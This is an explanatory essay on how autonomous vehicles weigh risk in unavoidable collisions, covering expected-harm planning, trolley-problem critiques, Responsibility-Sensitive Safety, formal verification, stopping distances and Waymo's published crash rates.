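# Setting risk parameters for unavoidable collisions in autonomous vehicles, and why no vehicle can be made perfectly safe

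## What an unavoidable collision is and how its risk is described

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. These vehicles already carry passengers on public roads, and one operator, Waymo, reports more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In ordinary traffic the software can usually keep everyone nearby safe. Occasionally, every manoeuvre still open to the vehicle leads to some collision, and the collision is then called unavoidable.

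The transport researcher Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a simple one. A car is waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on all sides, and a distracted truck driver is approaching from behind. Complete knowledge of the scene and instant reactions would not save the car from being in a crash, though it might shift a little to soften the impact. An unavoidable collision becomes a dilemma situation when the remaining manoeuvres put different people at risk, so that choosing one distributes harm. The boxed-in car barely qualifies. A car that can hit either a van or a cyclist does. (Some authors use "dilemma" for both.)

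### The planning loop

Driving software works in a loop that repeats several times a second. It first combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. It then predicts where each road user is likely to go. Finally, it generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and selects one. The car follows that trajectory briefly before the loop restarts with new data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this sequence in a working fleet, where one component fuses the sensor readings and a later one predicts other people's behaviour and produces trajectories for the car.

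The choice of manoeuvre falls in the planning stage. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, show what it consists of in a planner whose code they released:

1. The planner samples many trajectories from the car's current state and gives each one a risk value for every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One test is whether a trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
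3. Within the best level that still contains any trajectories, it computes a cost for each. In normal driving the cost adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination.
4. It executes the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then returns to the first step.

If no trajectory reaches the top level, this design drops comfort and progress from the cost function and considers only risk. It therefore needs no separate program for unavoidable collisions. By contrast, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a vehicle that switches from its normal driving procedure to a different deliberation procedure in a dilemma situation. The paper's example uses half-second decision steps.

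Some manufacturers do not separate the stages. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network turns raw camera images into steering commands, and no identifiable line of code picks the manoeuvre. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that competitors increasingly rely on such systems and that this introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is difficult to trace a decision through one large network. Waymo's own cars have a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop but does not explain what happens when every proposed trajectory fails the check.

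### Probability, harm and expected harm

A planner cannot predict a manoeuvre's outcome with certainty, so it works with estimates. The first is the collision probability, the chance that a given trajectory ends in contact with a given road user. Much of the uncertainty comes from other people's movements. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that predicts a most likely path for each road user, surrounded by a two-dimensional bell curve of less likely positions. The collision probability rises as the car's planned position overlaps more of that curve.

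Collision risk can also depend on several uncertain estimates at once. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car whose software estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance that someone runs out, against a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot. These probabilities favour changing lanes, but they leave out how severe each crash would be.

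Harm is the number that fills this gap. It expresses how badly a person would fare in a given collision, usually on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury the scale recognises). Multiplying collision probability by harm, and adding up over the possible outcomes, gives expected harm, which most planners simply call "risk":

expected harm of a trajectory = Σ (probability of each outcome × harm in that outcome)

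Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, give an invented example simple enough to calculate by hand. A self-driving car has four trajectories left. It can collide with an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement, or a wall. Each cell in the table below is a collision probability multiplied by a harm, and the last column is the sum of the row.

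| The car heads for | Own passengers | Oncoming vehicle | Vehicle in front | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Vehicle in front | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrian | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Wall | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | 0.58 |

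Heading for the oncoming vehicle gives the lowest total. The third row is the safest for the car's own passengers, at 0.18, but has the highest total. A planner that counted only harm to its passengers would therefore mount the pavement and drive at the pedestrian. An expected harm means little unless the reader knows whose harm it includes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes this explicit with a planner that can switch between minimising risk from different road users' perspectives.

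Multiplying probability by severity also loses information. In the first row, the people in the oncoming vehicle face a 60% chance of a moderate injury, and the product, 0.24, is the same as for a 24% chance of the worst possible injury. Whether those two prospects are equally bad is a moral question, and anyone who uses expected harm alone assumes that they are.

Some expected harm always remains. Poszler and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which allows a safe vehicle to carry some risk. Residual risk is what remains after the makers have taken all reasonable safety measures. A planner with a risk limit of zero would find no usable trajectory and the car would stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Goodall similarly argues that a car that literally followed a rule against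 harming humans might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic always carries some chance of injuring someone.

### From trolley cases to risk

Public discussion of these choices started with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driverless car version, a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

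Goodall's 2014 paper gives a less tidy example, adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back in time and causes a severe one if it does not. Ranking the third option requires both the probability that the bus swings back and a judgment of how much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one. If a severe crash counts as twice as bad, squeezing past has a lower expected harm than the head-on crash only if the chance of the bus swinging back is above 50%. If it counts as four times as bad, the chance has to exceed 75%. Goodall calls the probabilities the most technically complex part of the calculation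 and the severities the most morally difficult.

By 2016 Goodall was arguing that the trolley problem was a poor model for the field. It offers two options where a real driver has many, fixes the outcomes in advance, and assumes perfect knowledge of the scene. In the tunnel case, it leaves out the option of swerving as far as possible without touching the wall, after which the child might move just enough to survive. Goodall still thought such cases were useful for drawing out people's intuitions and stress-testing a proposed policy, but he worried that critics could dismiss the whole subject by pointing out how unlikely the cases are.

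His replacement was risk management, the practice of weighing every possible event by its magnitude and its probability. He took a worked table from a patent that Google obtained in 2015. A car has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could pull into the left lane to see better. The table multiplies a magnitude by a probability for each thing that could go wrong:

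- Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road: 100,000 × 0.001% = 1.
- A vehicle striking the car from behind: 10,000 × 0.03% = 3.
- A collision with an oncoming vehicle: 20,000 × 0.01% = 2.
- A collision with a large truck: 5,000 × 0.01% = 0.5.

The risks of the four crashes add up to 6.5. The table also lists interfering with a right turn at the light, with a magnitude of 50 and, if the car plans to turn, a probability of 100%. That gives it a risk of 50, more than seven times the total for the crashes. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples, but the table shows how much the result depends on the values chosen.

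The larger change is that the language of risk also applies to ordinary driving, when nobody is about to die. How far to stay from a cyclist and how closely to follow the car ahead become questions of the same kind as the tunnel dilemma, with smaller probabilities of harm. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless vehicles also treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Describing these choices as risks still involves moral assumptions, as Gibea and Uszkai (2026) point out in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. They cite the European Union's rules on bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars. The rules moved some risk from pedestrians to the people inside the car, on the moral ground that pedestrians are far more vulnerable in a crash.

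### Whose values, and who makes the choice

In AI research, value alignment means getting a system to act in keeping with human values. A vehicle should therefore choose manoeuvres that the people affected can accept, whether they are in the car or walking past it. These people want different things. A passenger may well expect her own car to favour her somewhat, especially with her family on board, but a pedestrian has not agreed to that.

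Copying human drivers would not settle how an autonomous vehicle should act in an unavoidable collision. Goodall describes a driver who shoves a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to escape a crash. Software that learned from recordings of human driving might learn to do the same, although few people would defend it on reflection. Evans and colleagues conclude that a policy has to be acceptable enough for people to trust the vehicles, and moral enough to exclude people's worst inclinations. They deliberately leave open how to strike that balance.

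A later paper by the same research group, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes structural ethics from tactical ethics. Structural ethics concerns how people design a system and account for it. A manufacturer violates it by hiding its car's limits from buyers, as does a service that collects data on road users for vague purposes. Tactical ethics concerns how a particular manoeuvre distributes harm. Its name comes from the three layers of driving: a strategic layer plans the trip, a tactical layer deals with nearby road users, and an operational layer carries out the result. The paper illustrates the difference with a coffee machine that has one dose of sugar left and two people who want it, one of whom has dangerously low blood sugar. Making the machine transparent and accountable is good, but does not determine who should get the sugar.

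Even regular driving can shift risk from some people to others, so the boundary Evans and colleagues draw between structural and tactical ethics is not sharp. They hold that structural ethics is enough in regular driving, where the car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and that tactical ethics applies when claims conflict. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise overall harm, it would move slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. No claims openly conflict, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes, without having been consulted. Evans and colleagues partly concede the point in their mathematics, where the weights on different people's safety apply in normal driving as well as in a collision.

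They say bluntly that the designers make the moral choice, not the machine. They argue that a computer cannot deliberate about dignity or fairness because it manipulates symbols whose meaning programmers and users supply. They imagine a second coffee machine, which serves people without being asked and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The discrimination is real even though the machine has no concept of age or sex, and correcting it requires changing the program.

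The timing alone supports this conclusion, even if one doubts the philosophy of meaning behind it. A human driver improvises in the moment, but Goodall observes that programmers settle a vehicle's response months or years before the crash. Neural networks complicate this because no one writes out their rules, but people still select the training data and decide what to reward. Goodall warned early on that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a network, and that only long-term crash statistics would reveal it. A company can't avoid the matter by declining to think about it. The US Department of Transportation, in a passage that Poszler and colleagues quote, notes that programming can establish a decision rule with ethical consequences even where nobody intended one.

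### The parameters

Some engineers and regulators doubt that dilemma situations need parameters of their own. Any planner that works with expected harm nevertheless contains most of the following, and someone has to set them:

- The test for an unavoidable collision: which duties the software checks, such as sparing the passengers, sparing everyone else and obeying traffic law, and how much risk counts as a breach.
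- The model that produces collision probabilities, and how many seconds ahead it runs.
- The scale for harm: what sits at the top of it, and which facts about a crash, such as speed, mass and angle of impact, go into the estimate.
- The weight on each road user's harm. This includes any ethical valence, a weight that reflects what society finds acceptable, and any discount for a person who caused the danger.
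- The decision rule that turns everyone's expected harm into one manoeuvre and, if it mixes several principles, the weight on each.
- The rate at which the planner may trade risk against comfort and journey time in ordinary driving.
- The maximum acceptable risk, above which the planner may use a trajectory only if nothing better exists, along with any separate limits on probability and on harm.

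## Why no vehicle can be made perfectly safe

Five arguments support the claim that no vehicle can be perfectly safe. A moving car needs distance to stop. Its planner cannot rule out reaching a position where a collision is unavoidable. Other people can cause a crash whatever the car does. Sensors, software and hardware fail, sometimes in situations that nobody foresaw. Someone may also attack the system. Better engineering weakens some of these arguments far more than others.

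### Stopping distance

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose it needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person in the road and apply the brakes, and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance has two parts:

- Distance covered during the delay: 13.9 × 0.2 ≈ 2.8 m.
- Distance covered while braking: speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 16 ≈ 12.1 m.

The car therefore needs about 15 m to stop. If a person steps out 10 m ahead, the delay uses up 2.8 m and leaves 7.2 m for braking. The car's speed when it reaches the person is the square root of 13.9² − (2 × 8 × 7.2), which is about 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

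| Initial speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching a person 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | stops, barely |
| 45 km/h | 12.3 m | 22 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | 47 km/h |

Faster electronics help only up to a point. Even with no delay, the car would still need 12 m to stop from 50 km/h and would hit the person at about 21 km/h. A human driver who took a full second to brake would hit them at the full 50 km/h. Swerving does not help much either. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at the same 8 m/s², moving over by 1.5 m takes about 0.6 seconds after the delay, and the car travels 11 m during the delay and the swerve combined.

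At any speed above zero, a car needs some distance to stop, about a metre at 10 km/h. The argument that no vehicle can be perfectly safe also depends on somebody being able to appear within that distance. A child can do so on a street lined with parked cars, though nobody can on a fenced test track.

The faster a car is moving, the longer it takes to stop and the further ahead it must predict. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) gives stopping times from 100 km/h of three seconds for a passenger car and eight seconds for a loaded tractor-trailer. Truly safe travel would require accurately predicting what every nearby vehicle will do over that time, which he considers impossible when vehicles drive close together.

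### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists call the position of the car in the example an inevitable collision state, a term Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A robot is in such a state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. This depends on the robot's own dynamics, such as its speed and braking power, and on how the obstacles move. A textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the simple case of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. At low speeds the set of such states is hardly larger than the obstacles themselves, but it grows dramatically as speed rises.

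A planner can avoid hitting a fixed obstacle, such as a wall, by checking every planned trajectory and rejecting any that enters an inevitable collision state. With people and cars, whether a collision is inevitable depends on what they do next, which the planner has to guess. Pek and Althoff note in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that computing these states in arbitrary traffic takes a lot of computation, and that most work reduces it by assuming a single predicted path for each road user. A planner built that way will miss states where a collision becomes inevitable only when someone departs from the prediction. If it instead allows for everything that other people could physically do, almost any position in traffic looks like an inevitable collision state.

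The usual response is to work with probabilities. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how likely a collision is from a given state, and let the robot proceed if the estimate is low enough. This makes the robot less likely to enter a state from which it cannot avoid a collision, but does not rule it out, and a large fleet will eventually encounter rare events. If the chance of entering such a state were one in a million per hour of driving, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would enter one about once every ten days.

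*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports a more encouraging theoretical result, safety over an unlimited time in two special cases, but acknowledges that no one can ensure this in general. In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) likewise concludes that no one can guarantee that robots sharing space with people will never be in a collision. Vice, covering an earlier paper of his, wrote that a crash-proof car would have to predict the future perfectly.

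### Other people's behaviour

A car may be unable to avoid a collision even if it predicts one accurately. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle of a highway with other cars on all sides has no such action available, because it cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Forbidding the car to get into that position would mean "staying in the parking lot", since driving on any highway with more than two lanes leads to it.

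Their answer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that promises something weaker. A car that follows the rules may be in an accident but will never *cause* one. The three authors worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems and has an obvious interest in a standard that separates involvement from blame. Still, the idea comes from ordinary law. The duty of care in tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and it lets them make reasonable assumptions about what others will do. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

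1. Never run into the back of the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not force your way through when another driver fails to yield, even if you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the method works. On a single lane, the rear car must keep a gap large enough for the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes hard without warning while the rear car is still accelerating. The minimum gap is

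d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car promises to brake at b_min or harder, and it assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

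With illustrative values of 50 km/h for both cars, a response time of 0.2 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the minimum gap is about 7.8 m. If the gap shrinks below the minimum, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The step-by-step proof that the rear car never hits the front one starts with a safe gap when the car begins to drive, then shows that each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking restores it or stops the car before contact.

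The proof fails if the front car decelerates faster than b_max, which could happen if it has good brakes or hits a stationary truck. Raising b_max covers more of these cases but requires a larger gap. At 10 m/s² the gap in the example grows to 10.2 m. Allowing for an instant stop increases it to 19.8 m, which means treating every car ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Their guarantee therefore depends on adjustable assumptions, and someone has to choose how much bad behaviour counts as reasonable.

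The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) paper also proves that there would be no accidents if everyone followed its rules and kept to its assumptions, a result it calls utopia. On real roads, a car can follow the rules perfectly and still hit someone. The rule about avoiding accidents applies only when a car can avoid one without causing another, so RSS leaves open what the car should do when every way of avoiding one crash causes a different one. Goodall, writing three years before RSS appeared, objected to the broader habit of treating absence of liability as ethical behaviour, and thought an automated vehicle should protect even the people who are at fault.

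### Why standing still is no escape

A car that refuses to move unless it can prove its path is safe will get stuck among people, which is known as the freezing robot problem. To be certain of avoiding a pedestrian, the planner has to avoid every place she could reach. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m after one second and anywhere within 6 m after three. A typical lane is about 3.5 m wide, so one person at the kerb can block a whole lane and most of the next in the planner's forecast, even if she is only waiting for a bus. With a few more people around, no path remains. Althoff and colleagues found that a robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait in too many situations, so they accept some probability of collision.

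Stopping doesn't guarantee safety either. The car boxed in at a red light is already stationary when the truck hits it. A car that halts in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it, and sudden braking in ordinary traffic risks a rear-end crash. Goodall describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. To a sensor, this looks identical to the start of a rear-end collision. A car designed to guarantee safety would have to dodge many such drivers every day, which Goodall calls both impractical and dangerous.

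In *Will the driver Seat Ever be Empty?*, Fraichard proposes guaranteeing a level of safety short of perfect, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He thinks engineers can guarantee, for example, that if a collision must happen, the self-driving vehicle will be at rest when it does. This guarantee is very useful for a slow delivery robot on a pavement, since a stationary robot seldom injures anyone, but much less useful on a motorway, where a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard.

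### Faults and unforeseen situations

Real cars can also malfunction, a possibility this section has so far left out. Goodall takes four causes of collision from the robotics literature: hardware failures, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning. Hardware often wears out gradually, which gives some warning, whereas software fails suddenly. In an error of perception, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian, or it may classify her correctly but misjudge whether she is about to step off the kerb.

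Engineers usually respond with redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems, so that one can detect what the other misses. If each missed one object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million times. But the errors may not be independent, since heavy snow can blind several kinds of sensor at once. Even the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for their own system allows one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers.

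Their paper also distinguishes two kinds of safety that people often confuse. Functional safety means that the electronics and code operate without faults, and the car industry has a mature standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety means that the car makes good decisions when everything operates as intended. A car with flawless electronics can still drive into someone because its logic was wrong.

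Unforeseen situations are harder to deal with than broken parts, because nobody can estimate the rate of an event that nobody has thought of. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes the environment of these vehicles as having almost infinite possibilities. It also lists unpredictability and opacity among the features that set AI apart from earlier vehicle technology. In one of its examples, a manufacturer could tune a system to react to the standard pedestrian dummy used on test tracks, but the system could still fail with real pedestrians who look and dress differently.

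A vehicle can also cause unexpected situations itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a software update that makes a car behave oddly once in 100 million times, confusing nearby human drivers. A simulator that predicted the old software's accident rate very accurately might not model how drivers react to the new behaviour, because nobody had seen it before.

Autonomous vehicles have already failed on the road. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026), Defant lists a Waymo car that had trouble near a construction zone, a self-driving vehicle that passed a stopped school bus, and a Waymo that struck a child in January 2026. Defant argues that humans make more mistakes and deadlier ones. That may well be right, but a vehicle can be safer than human drivers without being perfectly safe.

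### Deliberate attack

Vehicles can also fail because someone attacks them. Engineers can make random faults rare and multiply the small probabilities of independent faults to estimate how often they will coincide. This estimate does not account for an attacker, who looks for cases the engineers missed. Two independent sensors seldom fail at the same moment by chance, but someone who understands both can try to mislead both. A flaw that would appear once in a billion hours of normal driving may appear on the first day if someone finds it and triggers it on purpose.

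Defenders must also protect every route into the system, including the sensors, wireless connections, suppliers' components, maintenance equipment and staff, while an attacker needs only one that works. Closing a route often has a drawback. A car with no outside connection would be harder to attack remotely, but its makers could not quickly send it a repair for a newly discovered fault. Because thousands of cars may run the same software, one weakness can affect a whole fleet at once, whereas a worn brake affects a single car.

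A vehicle cannot be made "100% secure" for much the same reason that it cannot be made "100% safe". Any proof of security relies on assumptions about what attackers can do and which parts of the system they can touch, and nobody can list every method that people will invent later. Some attacks need no computer skills, and encryption cannot prevent them. For example, a person can exploit a car's stopping distance by deliberately jumping in front of it when it is 10 m away. Regulators treat security as a separate duty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act lists cybersecurity alongside accuracy and robustness among its requirements for high-risk systems.

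### How much would a perfect vehicle change?

Many of these problems might disappear as the technology matures. Goodall tests this idea by asking what someone who promises complete safety must assume about the vehicle and its surroundings. He considers three cases.

Every system engineers have built has occasionally failed. All five arguments apply to imperfect vehicles, the only kind that exists today.

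A vehicle with flawless parts and complete awareness of its surroundings should be able to avoid anything that stands still, but stopping distances and other people's behaviour would still limit its safety. The best it can do is model how the human drivers around it are likely to behave and avoid the likely collisions. A crash can still follow when a driver does something unlikely.

If every vehicle on the road were a perfect automated one, able to predict the others' movements and communicate with them by radio, they should not collide with one another, but they could still hit animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Goodall cites US figures for 2000: 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. These figures show that many crashes don't involve a second driver, though they don't predict how often automated vehicles would crash, because the cars had human drivers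 and better cars would prevent many of the crashes. Goodall also thought an all-automated fleet was a long way off, since replacing 90% of the vehicles on American roads would take 30 years even if every new one were automated.

Perfection would therefore remove one argument completely and weaken two others. If a deer jumps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car still needs five metres more than that to stop. Complete safety in this case would require fencing off the road or lowering the speed, and the vehicle would then operate much like a train.

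### What formal verification guarantees

The most serious technical reply comes from formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) present a method that checks each trajectory while the car is driving. They prove "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Such a proof goes well beyond testing, which can only sample situations.

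In the method Pek and Althoff describe, an ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verification software then computes every place that each of them could legally occupy over the next few seconds. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car could still avoid all of those places, and from that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may follow the intended trajectory only as far as that moment, and only if a fail-safe trajectory exists.

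The guarantee that the car always has a fail-safe plan then follows by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every later cycle, the software tries to verify a new plan. If it succeeds, the car follows that plan; otherwise, the car continues with the previous one, whose fail-safe ending is still valid.

In 127 driving experiments with the verification software, a BMW had no collisions. One experiment used a deliberately bad planner, which aimed for random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam dummy of a car in its lane. The software let it drive for seven seconds, then took over and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian and around a simulated vehicle that had cut in.

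The method also largely avoids the freezing problem. Pek and Althoff applied it to recordings of a human driving a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 98.36% of 6,157 situations and would have intervened in the other 101. About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The others occurred mainly because the model lacked some right-of-way rules, and sometimes because the solver failed numerically. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

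This is an impressive result, but it rests on assumptions:

- Other road users obey traffic law. The prediction can adjust when it notices someone misbehaving, but it does not cover every possible violation.
- The sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view.
- People and vehicles stay within set physical limits. In the experiments the top speed for a pedestrian was 2 m/s, and a jogger moves faster than that.
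- The car follows its planned path to within a known margin, and its hardware works.

Each item is a condition of the guarantee and corresponds to one of the arguments against perfect safety, so the verification does not refute those arguments. Pek and Althoff acknowledge this, writing that if a collision still happens, they can prove that another road user broke the rules, though traffic law does not apply to a deer. If someone illegally steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can hit them at 32 km/h without violating the guarantee.

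They criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which may not hold. This criticism is fair, but their own method assumes that people follow legal rules. The difference is that their method allows for everything the law permits other people to do, and recomputes it in each situation.

Later work has made the proofs more trustworthy. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents RSS less as a way of driving than as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of RSS in a theorem prover, software that checks every logical step. The proof carries over to the compiled code, so an error in turning the mathematics into a program is much less likely, but it covers only speeding up and braking along a lane. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed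 Traffic* (2018) puts the reach of guarantees of this kind at one or two seconds ahead. Pek and Althoff's version has no such time limit, since each plan ends in a safe state.

### "It should never reach that point"

Another reply is less mathematical and probably more common among engineers. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the driverless trolley problem a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), his reason is that an autonomous car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. The French car site adds "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). The idea is at least ten years old, as it appears in the headline of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016).

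There is much truth in this. An unavoidable collision often results from a driving mistake made several seconds earlier. In the stopping-distance example, a car that had slowed to 40 km/h beside the parked cars would have stopped a few centimetres short of the person. An autonomous car can slow down for every bus stop and every ball that rolls into the road, and its monitoring doesn't lapse through boredom. Trolley cases tend to obscure this because they begin after the chance to avoid a collision has passed.

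Twohig's rule does not hold in every case, because it assumes that the car can always detect danger in advance and that slowing down always removes it. The boxed-in car at the red light got there without any earlier mistake. In a comment under the Techdirt article, a former driving instructor who agreed with the engineers said he used to ask his classes about a driver who runs into thick fog, where slowing down risks a crash from behind. Caution also has practical limits, since a car would have to pass every parked van at less than 10 km/h to be sure of stopping for anyone who might step out one metre ahead. The rule is an excellent aim for a designer and should make dilemma situations rarer, but the software still needs some response for the times when the aim is not met.

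### "Some risk" and "this risk"

The fact that every vehicle design carries some risk does not by itself excuse a particular crash, just as the danger of all surgery does not excuse a hospital whose staff fail to wash their hands. A different design might still have reduced the risk of that crash. Showing that none could have requires evidence comparing the design that crashed with its alternatives.

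Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes a version of this point against Waymo, which had said that it had a plan for the day one of its cars killed someone. The article objects that people should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone. The arguments above rule this out as a guarantee, but they are compatible with it as a demand that nobody treat any given death as acceptable for the sake of progress. A company should try to prevent every death and still prepare for one.

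Each of these arguments leaves room to make vehicles safer. Physics fixes the stopping distance at a given speed, but the operator chooses the speed. Nobody can eliminate sensor faults, but a company can add a sensor or keep its cars off the road in heavy snow. Some of these measures aren't worth taking, but that is a judgment about acceptable risk, not about what is possible. After a crash, investigators therefore have to ask not only whether the car could have avoided it in the last half-second, but also how the car got into that situation and whether a different speed, position or design would have let it avoid the crash.

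Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* that Waymo uses a virtual driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents. Servan (2026), in *Waymo invente un "conducteur humain virtuel" pour tester ses voitures autonomes*, describes ReD as a reference driver that simulates a careful human, so that Waymo can compare that person's reflexes with those of its cars. If ReD would have avoided a crash, the crash was avoidable. A crash that ReD would not have avoided may still have been avoidable, because a machine that brakes within 0.2 seconds and looks in every direction at once should avoid some crashes that a careful human could not.

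## Measuring the risk that remains

Researchers estimate the remaining risk from driving records. They usually divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles driven, then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. American operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison.

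### Waymo's record

Waymo reports on its safety hub that its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, with no human driver in the car, up to June 2026. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
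|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were other people's fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. They amount to about 182 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,023 under the benchmark.

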